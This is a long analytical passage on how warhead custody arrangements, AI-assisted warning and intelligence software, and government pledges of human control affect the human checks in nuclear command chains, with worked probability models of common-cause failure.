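Sealed canisters are one reason to doubt that separate storage adds a human check. India now stores some missiles, including the long-range Agni-V, in canisters that protect them from dust and damp and also serve as launchers. A crew can drive the canister to a site and fire quickly. Fitting a warhead later would presumably mean opening the canister, so it is easier to attach the warhead before sealing the missile inside. The scientists who hold the warheads would then hand them over when the missile enters service, perhaps years before any order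 to use it.

Missile submarines are the other reason. Kristensen and Korda take the canisters and the submarine patrols as signs that India could be moving towards joining some warheads to missiles in peacetime. But they count only a small number of warheads as possibly deployed, all on one submarine that patrols occasionally. The Wire reports in its headline that India deploys 12 warheads, although the SIPRI finding it quotes includes the word "may". India's first missile submarine can carry 12 short-range K-15 missiles, so the figure may reflect the boat's capacity more than knowledge of what was aboard.

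### Pakistan

In Pakistan, the prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use. A general normally heads its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which has custody of the warheads. Strategic commands in the army, air force and navy operate the missiles and aircraft. Outsiders generally believe that Pakistan stores warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, and possibly in pieces, but they can't check this. If they are right, the division would have to release a warhead and send it to the service that would fire it before a missile could be armed.

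Storing warheads apart from missiles protects against a rogue missile unit or a theft from a missile base. It offers a civilian government less protection, since military officers run both the organisation that holds the warheads and the one that holds the missiles. A prime minister who opposed a strike could refuse permission but would have no civilian custodians to withhold the warheads.

Separate storage is hardest to maintain for Pakistan's short-range missiles. The Nasr, first tested in 2011, has a range of about 60 to 70 kilometres and is meant to stop an Indian armoured invasion, so its launchers would have to be near the border, perhaps close to advancing tanks. If the warheads stayed in a distant depot, they might arrive too late or have to travel through a battle. If Pakistan sent them forward early, officers under attack would hold complete weapons, as Pliyev's men could have done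 in Cuba. Pakistani officials insist that the national authority would keep control throughout. Electronic locks might help, but once the warheads had left the depot, its custodians could not take them back.

In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons in the two countries' worst fighting in decades. According to Kristensen and Korda, analysts think some of those bases have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to avoid a nuclear crisis. But a Pakistani commander who saw India hit these bases would have a reason to ask for warheads sooner next time.

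### What the delay costs

The main objection to separate custody is that an enemy can destroy a depot. Suppose a country keeps all its warheads in four depots, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of destroying all four. If the country spreads the same warheads over 50 mobile launchers, each just as likely to be destroyed, the chance of losing them all is about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). Depots deep inside mountains would be harder to destroy, but a country with only a few would rely heavily on that protection.

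Chinese leaders accepted this risk for decades. According to the Arms Control Association, they kept top civilians in control even though this made the arsenal less survivable. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that fear for the arsenal's survival is now the main reason for its growth. American weapons have become better at finding and destroying missiles, and American defences might stop the few that survived. If he is right, the same fear also gives China a reason to take warheads out of storage.

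Kristensen and colleagues think the danger of a surprise attack is smaller than this suggests, because a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads. They add that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. Their argument is a good reason not to keep missiles armed in peacetime, but it holds only if the leadership sends out the warheads before the depots or the roads come under attack.

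That assumption creates pressure to move warheads to their missiles early in a crisis, because a leader who waits too long may lose them. Moving them early removes the check before the leader has decided whether to fire. The other side may also see the convoys and conclude that an attack is coming. China's DF-26 missile makes such signs harder to read because it can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers but only about 100 nuclear warheads for them, so a rival watching a brigade prepare to fire may not know which kind it has loaded. Separate custody therefore protects better against a false alarm in calm times than in a crisis like that of October 1962.

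Warheads are also easier to steal, attack or damage on a road than in a bunker, and every transfer is another chance for a mistake. A transfer adds a human check only if the people on each side inspect what they are handing over. In August 2007, American airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles before take-off, but nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

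Separate custody is less risky for a country with another force that would survive an attack. If submarines that are hard to find carried complete weapons, the land-based missiles could safely wait for their warheads. The country would keep the custodians' check on land but give it up at sea. China is poorly placed to do this because its submarines are noisy and their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where most of the boats are based. India's submarines might eventually let it keep its land-based warheads in storage, but only if it doesn't seal them into the canisters first.

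## What is being automated now, and what have governments promised?

The custodians who store and move warheads do mostly physical work. Most other people below the leader handle information: they read sensors, compare reports, write assessments, prepare options and pass on messages. Armed forces are beginning to give parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software that has learned its task from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote.

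Simpler automation is much older. The radar at Beale transmits its data whether or not the crew wants it to, and NORAD's computers were already generating messages with missile counts in 1980. The boundary between such software and AI is vague, so two well-informed people can disagree about whether the same warning system contains any AI.

### What the United States already uses

According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, simpler forms of AI are already used in parts of NC3, including the early-warning sensors, though the memo doesn't name a system. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use.

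The two probably mean different things by AI. One writer could call software that separates a rocket's heat from sunlight by matching patterns simple AI, while another could call it ordinary signal processing. Even so, Shanahan's claim is hard to reconcile with a statement he quotes later in the same article. General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" (ML is machine learning). The claim and the quotation are compatible only if "formal procedures" excludes the staff work before a decision, where most of the checkpoints are.

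Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, went further in March 2026. In written testimony to Congress, quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), he described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to interpret "vast data streams". The testimony is the clearest official sign that the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces is using AI. But Correll was describing his part in a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, which gave him a reason to make the change sound large. The data streams could also be anything from missile warnings to maintenance records.

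Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. They gave the cybersecurity of NC3 networks as an example of nuclear work that continued. That work could still affect a warning officer. If security software shut off a data link that looked compromised, for example, the officer might lose the second source that exposes a false alarm.

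### Plans and guesses

The table separates reported uses from plans and proposals.

| Function | Reported in use | Planned or proposed | Whose work it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Simpler AI in early-warning sensors (Federation of American Scientists) | Faster processing of satellite, radar and signals data | Radar crews, warning officers |
| Combining reports | AI that interprets data at STRATCOM, purpose unclear | Joining nuclear and conventional networks (Kimball) | Command-post staff |
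| Intelligence analysis | Yes, outside NC3 (Scharre and Depp) | AI agents that work across several systems (Shanahan) | Intelligence analysts |
| Drafting options | None reported | Strike options in minutes instead of hours | Planners, lawyers, STRATCOM's commander |
| Message handling | None reported for launch orders | None reported for launch orders | Pentagon duty team, launch crews |
| Maintenance | Network security, models of ageing warheads | Warhead design and safety | Network operators, weapons scientists |

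The warhead work matters least for the checkpoints, because nobody on a missile attack conference needs its results. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, uses AI to simulate how weapons age, in some cases with a "digital twin", a detailed computer copy of an existing weapon. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, this carries less operational risk than using AI in warning or decision support, although a poorly secured model could leak weapons secrets.

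Plans for the other functions are clearer about speed than about the role of people. In 2021, a US commission on AI said that data usually travelled from a sensor to a weapon "through a series of humans". It predicted that AI would automate some of the intermediate stages, and that the process would later become more like a web, with software combining data from many sensors and passing the results to people and machines. Kimball reads the passage as covering both nuclear and conventional operations. The quoted phrase fairly describes the chain from Beale to the president, but the commission was making a forecast, not reporting on any nuclear programme.

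Using software to draft options is somewhere between a plan and speculation. Cotton has said publicly that he wanted to prepare options within minutes, but not how much of them software would write. Kimball describes an algorithm that would give the president a menu of nuclear and conventional responses after an attack, but he attributes the idea to unnamed advocates of AI and does not identify a system that does this. A machine that orders a launch by itself is even further from being a plan, since its supporters are outside commentators and STRATCOM's commanders have ruled it out.

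Russia and China publish much less about their command systems, so Shanahan's finding of no evidence, which covers them too, is weaker in their case. Russia inherited considerable automation that predates modern AI, including Perimeter and the rule that may have forwarded the largest warnings directly to the top of the command chain. China's new early-warning network presumably relies on a lot of software, but outsiders can't tell whether that software was trained on data, or what the officers who receive its alerts can do if they doubt them.

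### How AI can enter without anyone installing it

Shanahan thinks governments can fairly easily prohibit a machine from launching nuclear weapons. He is more worried about the systems around NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them or could. He considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter these neighbouring systems.

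Suppose a computer-vision program like those the Pentagon developed under Project Maven counts mobile missile launchers leaving a base. An analyst puts the count in a report. Another analyst uses a language model to summarise a dozen such reports, and the summary that reaches STRATCOM mentions unusual activity among the enemy's missile forces. That night a satellite signals a launch. The officers on the warning conference call are more inclined to believe the warning because of the summary, and they may not know that software counted the launchers or chose what went into the summary. If the program had mistaken fuel trucks for launchers, the error would have reached the call even though nobody had put AI into the warning system.

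An enemy could use the same route deliberately. Shanahan mentions faked recordings of political or military leaders, and disinformation written to set off the indicators that analysts watch. He also judged in 2025 that language models were too brittle and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his point about hidden influence applies to good models too, because analysts will use a reliable tool more often and may see less reason to mention that they used it.

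The distinction between direct and indirect entry may not last. Kimball writes that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. A program bought for conventional war would then run on networks that also serve the nuclear forces, and a badly configured update could affect both systems.

AI can also weaken checkpoints in a country that doesn't use it. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising if one state can continuously track another's mobile launchers and submarines. Such tracking would add to the pressure on the tracked state to give up separate custody.

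### What each promise covers

The official commitments to human control differ in how much of the chain they cover, and the difference comes down to a few words.

In a 2022 UN working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the work of those who send information up the chain, with its warning officers, intelligence staff and the commander who briefs the president. "Executing" covers the work of those who send orders down it and carry them out, including the Pentagon team that composes the order and the crews who act on it. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, which makes the promise broader because it applies to any machine that takes over such an action. The promise is weakest in the word "critical", because each government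 that made it decides which actions qualify. NORAD's verdict on whether an attack is under way surely does, but the decision by the second lieutenant at Beale to mark a radar track as doubtful might not.

In a 2023 draft declaration on the military use of AI, the US State Department recommended this wording to all governments, but the published version contains no reference to nuclear weapons. Kimball adds that work on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration.

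Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the person with final authority. Either country could let software judge the warning, write the options and transmit the order without breaking this promise, as long as a person made the decision. Scharre and Depp still call the agreement a valuable first step, and it committed China publicly.

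In section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. On a natural reading, the principle rules out any design in which the weapons fire unless somebody objects. It does not cover warning officers, whose work is over by the time the president decides, and it does not require the people who carry out the decision to use any judgement.

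The United States and Russia both made new statements in their national reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Kimball quotes. The United States promises that a human will always be "in the loop", both in the work that informs a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use and in carrying that decision out. This again covers both the information going up to the president and the orders coming down, and because it includes ending nuclear use, it also covers orders to stop. But the 2022 paper promised human involvement in every critical action, while the new report promises only "a human". One officer watching a screen as information goes up and another pressing a button as orders come down might be enough to meet that promise.

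Russia's May 2026 report gives human involvement and judgement "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". That field could include every post in the chain, but the only people the passage mentions are the country's highest military and political leaders, who are to exercise strict oversight. Human judgement could be decisive in this sense even if machines did everything before the last step.

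| Text | Warning and intelligence staff | The leader's decision | Message staff and launch crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Yes, if their actions are "critical" | Yes | Yes, if their actions are "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes, someone must act |
| US treaty report, 2026 | At least one person | Yes | At least one person |
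| Russian treaty report, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes, through oversight of the systems | Yes | Yes, through oversight of the systems |

### The votes at the United Nations

The last text in the table, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, so a government can't satisfy it just by showing that a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that put this into effect and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. One reason it gives is the danger that AI will shorten the time people have to respond.

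"Oversight" is weaker than "involvement" in one respect, because a supervisor can oversee a system that does the assessment alone, whereas an officer involved in the assessment presumably does some of it. The resolution is also not legally binding.

Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine states that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so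 it must have abstained.

France, Britain and the United States, the three governments behind the 2022 paper, all voted against a resolution that demands human control. The resolution quotes their wording with approval but credits only France and Britain. Their votes did not cancel the earlier promise, and the United States made a similar one the next year.

The United States explained its opposition to a more general resolution on military AI. It had supported an earlier version in 2024, but now said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. It may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution. France and Britain were not among the five countries that voted against the general resolution in committee, so they probably objected to something specific to the nuclear one. The nuclear resolution opens by reaffirming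 that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use, and it calls for governments to publish doctrines about systems they keep secret. A government could vote against it for either reason without wanting to automate launches.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session as well. Countries that reject nuclear weapons altogether have kept pressing for human control of them. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum before the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. On 4 December 2026, the treaty's 75 members called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted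 the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

Kimball complains that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put a "human in the loop" into practice. They also have no agreed way to check one another's promises. An inspector would have little to check anyway, because none of the passages quoted here sets a minimum number of officers for a warning centre, a minimum time for their assessment, or a right for officers to see the raw sensor data when they doubt the software.

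## How does automation weaken the checks below the leader?

The official promises about AI differ in how much of the chain they cover, but all of them leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with a person. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand that decision to a machine anyway, but that AI is already making it likelier that humans will start a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly holds that human launch authority needs working safeguards to mean anything. The case for worrying about the posts below the leader runs as follows:

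1. A leader with minutes to decide can judge only what the chain delivers.
2. People in the chain have sometimes changed what it delivered, for example by reporting an alarm as false.
3. Automation can remove those people, or leave them at their posts without grounds for doubt.
4. So a leader can keep sole control of the decision while the protection against a false alarm falls.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption: that the software doesn't catch enough errors to make up for those that people stop catching.

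### Losing the post, or only its data

Automation weakens a check most simply by replacing the person who performs it. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that the order reached about thirty command centres, and that staff at all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not act on it. The order could only have raised readiness, not launched missiles. But if software had relayed it straight to the missile units, all of them would have gone on alert.

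At Beale, software could do the radar crew's job of analysing a track and rating how far to trust it, in less than the 60 seconds the crew has. The command posts would still receive a report with a confidence rating, and the officers there might not notice that no person had assigned it.

A post can also remain in place without the data that made it useful. On 3 June 1980, SAC's duty officers in Nebraska had NORAD's summary on one display and direct data from satellites and submarine-warning radars on another, so they could question the submarine-launched missiles in the summary. The summary then changed to show 2,020 land-based missiles and attributed them to radars whose data only NORAD received. As the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out, SAC had no direct signal to compare with that number.

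Podvig, who runs the project, asks readers to imagine replacing the summary with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might then settle nothing, because the people there might not know how the software reached its result.

The same alarm is a reason not to expect too much from raw data. NORAD gave the all-clear about three minutes after the first false display, judged the information false after about fifteen minutes, and issued a formal "no" after twenty-nine. The conference took another three minutes to end. Podvig finds no good explanation for the delay and thinks the officers followed their checklists over what their sensors showed them, though the checklists had no option for distrusting the system without knowing why it behaved as it did.

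### When reports no longer disagree

Officers learn a lot from conflicting reports. Suppose that, well into a supposed attack, one program estimates a 95 per cent chance that it is real from satellite data, and another estimates 5 per cent from radar data. An officer who sees both figures will suspect a broken sensor, but one who sees only the average of 50 per cent can't tell whether the sensors disagree or are both unsure. Better software could flag the conflict, but only if its designers had thought it worth showing.

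The United States already uses rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres for early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists. Officers may still see the separate inputs.

The Pentagon wants to combine much more data. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in September 2026 for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would merge video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. It would have to display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Peck presents it as a missile defence project and does not connect it with nuclear launch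 decisions. But missile defence crews and nuclear warning officers watch for many of the same missiles, so the alerts could reach both groups.

An officer at the warning centre would normally check whether a sensor warning fits the intelligence about the enemy. If the software has already used that intelligence to raise its score, she may count the same evidence twice.

The intelligence may also be wrong. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst working with AI had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so the report did have a human in the loop. People who call for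 a human in the loop probably imagine someone like Petrov, as Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*.

### Losing the habit of doubt

Petrov knew his system's faults because he worked on them. According to Chatham House, he had been debugging the system's main computer for several weeks, and twelve of its satellites had already failed. Podvig thinks Soviet operators generally knew that their warning equipment was unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals with that in mind. If a contractor trains and updates the software, a duty officer may know only that it usually works.

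Better software would also give officers less practice. The American command posts held several display conferences a day in 1979 and 1980, nearly all about something harmless. If a filter dismissed nine in ten of the detections that prompted them, the officers would confer only a few times a week. They would be less tired and have fewer chances to make a mistake. But the false alarms that got through would be the ones that looked most like attacks, and the officers would have spent years seeing the software be right. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that staff could lose so much skill that they would panic if the AI failed.

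### Contradicting a machine that superiors can also see

An officer who is the first to receive a warning can check it and include her doubts when she passes it on. If her superiors receive it at the same moment, her silence will look like agreement, so she has to contradict the warning openly if she doubts it. Petrov was probably in this position, because the alarm had gone up the chain automatically.

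The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to pass alerts directly to other machines as well as to operators. A program further along the chain could then start its own response before an operator had finished reading the alert.

The risk of blame also gives an officer a reason to accept a machine's assessment even when he doubts it. Suppose the colonel on duty at the Pentagon centre receives an assessment that an attack is 90 per cent likely. If he accepts it and it is false, he can blame the system, its makers and the officials who approved it. If he rejects it and the attack is real, he alone is responsible for the failure. This incentive adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag.

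Petrov was right but still received a reprimand. The system's chief designer also had a "stern conversation" with the defence minister, according to a semi-official history cited by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), but an officer deciding in the middle of the night can't count on the designers sharing the blame. Some participants in the American workshop thought leaders often accept AI more readily than their juniors do, while others expected older leaders to be more wary. If the first group is right, an officer in Petrov's position would be arguing with a leader who already trusts the machine.

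### Petrov's shift with a fused assessment

In a hypothetical repeat of the night of 26 September 1983, the same sunlight hits the same clouds, but software now combines the satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into a single assessment that every post sees. Petrov is still on duty, but contractors now maintain the software.

| Moment | In 1983 | With a fused AI assessment |
|---|---|---|
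| Sunlight hits the sensor | The computer took it for missile launches | Software with enough examples of such reflections might reject it |
| The alarm appears | The reliability rating was higher than Petrov thought possible that night | The screen gives 85 per cent, which looks reasonable |
| Petrov considers the number | Five missiles seemed too few for an attack | A written summary explains that five could be a first strike on command posts |
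| The crew looks for confirmation | The visual picture did not confirm a launch | The crew may have no separate picture |
| Petrov reports | His superiors had the alarm and wanted his opinion | They have the full assessment and ask why he disagrees |
| Radars should detect the missiles, after about 15 minutes | There was nothing to detect | The score falls, if the software gives the radars enough weight |

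The software might prevent the alarm. A program trained in 1983 would have had few examples of sunlight at the autumn equinox, because the satellite system had entered service only the previous winter. By 2000, Russia had more than 15 years of data on such natural effects, according to Forden and colleagues. A modern program would probably recognise Petrov's alarm as false, but it might not recognise a false alarm with a cause that nobody had recorded.

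If the alarm did appear, automation would most likely have changed the outcome at the point when Petrov reported. He had put the odds at 50/50, so with one or two fewer reasons for doubt he might have confirmed the attack. Chatham House writes that he checked the readings from other satellites and found that they matched the warning. Petrov remained suspicious, but a fused system might have treated the match as strong confirmation. It might also have counted reports from RYaN, the Soviet programme that looked for signs of a coming attack, as evidence that one was under way, although Chatham House describes those reports as often inflated.

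As Podvig argues, even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. The most likely harm is that Soviet forces would have spent about ten minutes at higher readiness, until the radars showed no missiles.

Russia may have less of this protection today. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, which could permit a response before anything explodes. But Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep enemies guessing, and thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

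### How well the premises hold

Besides relying on what the chain delivers, a president can draw on knowledge of the political situation, question the officers on the call, and wait. But Shanahan expects that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information. More data may not help a president as much as a warning officer who tells him that a sensor is broken.

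Any one officer's contribution is easy to exaggerate. Podvig thinks officers at the higher posts would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false whatever Petrov told them. They had caught a similar mistake in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Soviet far east was showing his equipment to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

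The upper layers may be enough when one lower post fails. But those layers also consisted of duty officers below the leader, and a government that automates assessment can automate their work too. If all the layers rely on the same software, they add much less protection than the same number of independent layers would.

Many posts never offered much protection. On 6 June 1980, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft although it had known for three days that the displays could be wrong. Podvig concludes from such cases that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, and that the design of the network and the assumptions behind it matter more than whether the technology is AI. Replacing an officer who would only have followed the checklist removes little protection. But it is hard to know in advance which officers those are, because the Soviet command centres that ignored the faulty alert order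 were supposed to carry out orders.

The best argument for automation is that a good system could show how uncertain its warnings are. If Petrov's screen had shown 40 per cent confidence instead of the highest reliability rating, he could have cited that figure when he called his superiors. Engineers can test a system's estimate that an object is a missile against many test and space launches, but they have no real nuclear missile attacks against which to test its estimate that one is under way. Combining the two estimates into one score would lead people to trust the second more than they should.

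Software could also supply facts that officers lack. In January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received the notice. A program that matched detections with announced launches could have identified the rocket if someone had entered the notice.

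Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think governments should estimate the probability of an accidental launch instead of asking whether a human is present. They suggest a limit such as 1 in 10 million per year, modelled on safety rules for nuclear power stations. Analysts would start from an error, such as threat data invented by an AI system, and estimate how likely each safeguard, including operators who check the original sensor data, is to catch it. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational factors are hard to include in such estimates.

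Software that raises fewer false alarms can still cause more false warnings to reach the leader if officers check its alarms less carefully. Suppose a warning centre receives ten false alarms a year and its officers wrongly confirm 1 in 100. The leader then receives an average of one false warning every ten years. New software cuts the false alarms to two a year, but the officers come to trust it and wrongly confirm 1 in 10. The leader now receives one false warning every five years. To keep the rate from rising, the officers would have to wrongly confirm no more than 1 in 20. These figures are hypothetical, and the real ones are not public.

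## How much do several checks protect if they share one machine?

A false alarm usually has to get past more than one post before it reaches the leader. Suppose three posts each fail to catch one false alarm in ten. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one post doesn't make mistakes at the others more likely, all three will miss a false alarm one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The real rates are not public, so the figures here and below are illustrative.

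Redundancy means giving several parts or people the same job. The usual argument for it is that the whole can be more reliable than any one of them. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that a system can be made as reliable as desired from enough unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes a classic statement of the consequence, that the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy grows.

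The argument does not hold if the parts fail together. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once because they all depend on the same thing. The nuclear power industry began modeling such failures in the 1970s. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the most widely used method is probably the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of one part's failures that come from a cause shared with the others.

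### From one in a thousand to one in 49

Let q be the chance that one check misses a false alarm. The model splits q into a shared part, βq, and a part that belongs to that check alone, (1 − β)q. All three checks miss the alarm if the shared cause occurs or if each fails for its own reasons:

P ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]³

If a fifth of each check's failures are shared, β is 0.2 and q is still 0.1. The shared part is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The separate part is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.08³ is about 0.0005. The sum is 0.0205, or about one in 49. (The formula ignores the small chance that both things happen at once, which barely changes the answer.)

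Nearly all of the risk that a false alarm gets past every check comes from the machine they share, so adding more checks hardly helps. Ten checks that share a machine would still let through one false alarm in 50, while ten independent checks would let through one in ten billion.

Suppose all three posts use the same machine, which halves each check's error to one in twenty but makes half of the remaining failures shared. The chance of a shared failure is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Each post also has a 0.025 chance of failing separately, so the chance that all three do is 0.025³, or about 0.00002. In total, the chain lets through about one false alarm in 40, which is 25 times as many as three independent people who each err one time in ten.

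| Who checks | Each check misses | Share of failures with a common cause | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 1 in 10 | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| People with some shared causes | 1 in 10 | 20% | 1 in 49 |
| People using a better machine | 1 in 20 | 20% | 1 in 99 |
| People relying more on that machine | 1 in 20 | 50% | 1 in 40 |
| People who always accept its output | 1 in 20 | 100% | 1 in 20 |

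Real officers also have some causes of error in common, so comparing the machine with perfectly independent people makes it look worse than it should. If people share a fifth of their failures, the machine improves the chain as long as less than about 41 per cent of the failures with it are shared. To match three independent people, that fraction would have to be below 2 per cent. A buyer therefore needs the supplier to report the shared fraction of failures as well as the software's accuracy.

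Engineers would find even a shared fraction of 20 per cent high for hardware. Rausand and Lundteigen cite an industrial standard whose checklist gives between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and an older checklist that reaches 30 per cent when every answer is the worst possible. But those checklists cover equipment such as sensors and valves. Three copies of one program given the same data will normally make the same mistake, so only the people who read the output can keep the shared fraction down.

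The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every check. The faulty chip in June 1980, for instance, never affected NORAD's own display.

### What three vetoes cost

The same checks can also stop a real warning or a valid order. If each of three checks blocks one valid message in twenty, a valid message gets past all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so together they block about 14 per cent of valid messages.

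Shared causes of error reduce the number of valid messages a chain wrongly blocks, because the posts tend to block the same ones. If half of the wrong blocks have a shared cause, a valid message faces a 2.5 per cent chance of a shared block and a 2.5 per cent chance of a separate one at each post. The chain then blocks 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6 per cent, of valid messages. So a common machine can make a chain better at passing valid messages while making it worse at stopping false ones. STRATCOM's reliability measure for its crews covers only valid messages, and a similar measure for the whole chain would show an improvement.

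A majority rule blocks fewer valid messages than giving each of three checks a veto. If two of three independent checks must object before a message stops, they block only 0.7 per cent of valid messages, but they let through one false alarm in 36. In the beta-factor model, shared causes of failure add the same amount to the risk whatever the voting rule.

### Why officers' mistakes come together

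Rausand and Lundteigen use the term "coupling factor" for a property that exposes several parts to the same fault. Their examples include the same software, staff, procedures, interface and location, and most of these could apply to a set of command posts.

Shared displays are the plainest case, as when one test scenario appeared at three headquarters in November 1979.

Shared training is harder to notice. Any officer who had attended the same briefings as Petrov would have shared his reason to doubt a report of five missiles, but would also have had a reason to believe a false report of five hundred. In the older of the two checklists, shared procedures can add more to beta than any other factor, including a lack of physical separation.

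Mistakes pass up and down the ranks. A colonel who has already called an attack real makes it harder for a lieutenant to object, and a confident report from below gives the colonel less reason to doubt. Strict definitions of common-cause failure exclude such chains of influence, so analysts of human error treat them separately. Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP, a standard method, has five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next, from zero to complete.

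At THERP's "high" level of dependence, a person who would otherwise err with probability p errs with probability (1 + p)/2 if the previous person has erred. For p = 0.1 that is 0.55, so three officers in a row all miss the alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about one in 33. At the "low" level the formula is (1 + 19p)/20, and the result is about one in 480. Three deferential officers with no machine could therefore do worse than the three posts with the shared machine.

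### When another safeguard backfires

Scott Sagan, who doubted that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were as harmless as officials claimed, argues that redundancy can do harm. He made the argument about guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to calls for more of them at American nuclear sites. The design researcher Donald Norman summarises Sagan's reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004): supposedly separate safeguards fail together, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking, and people take more risks when they feel protected.

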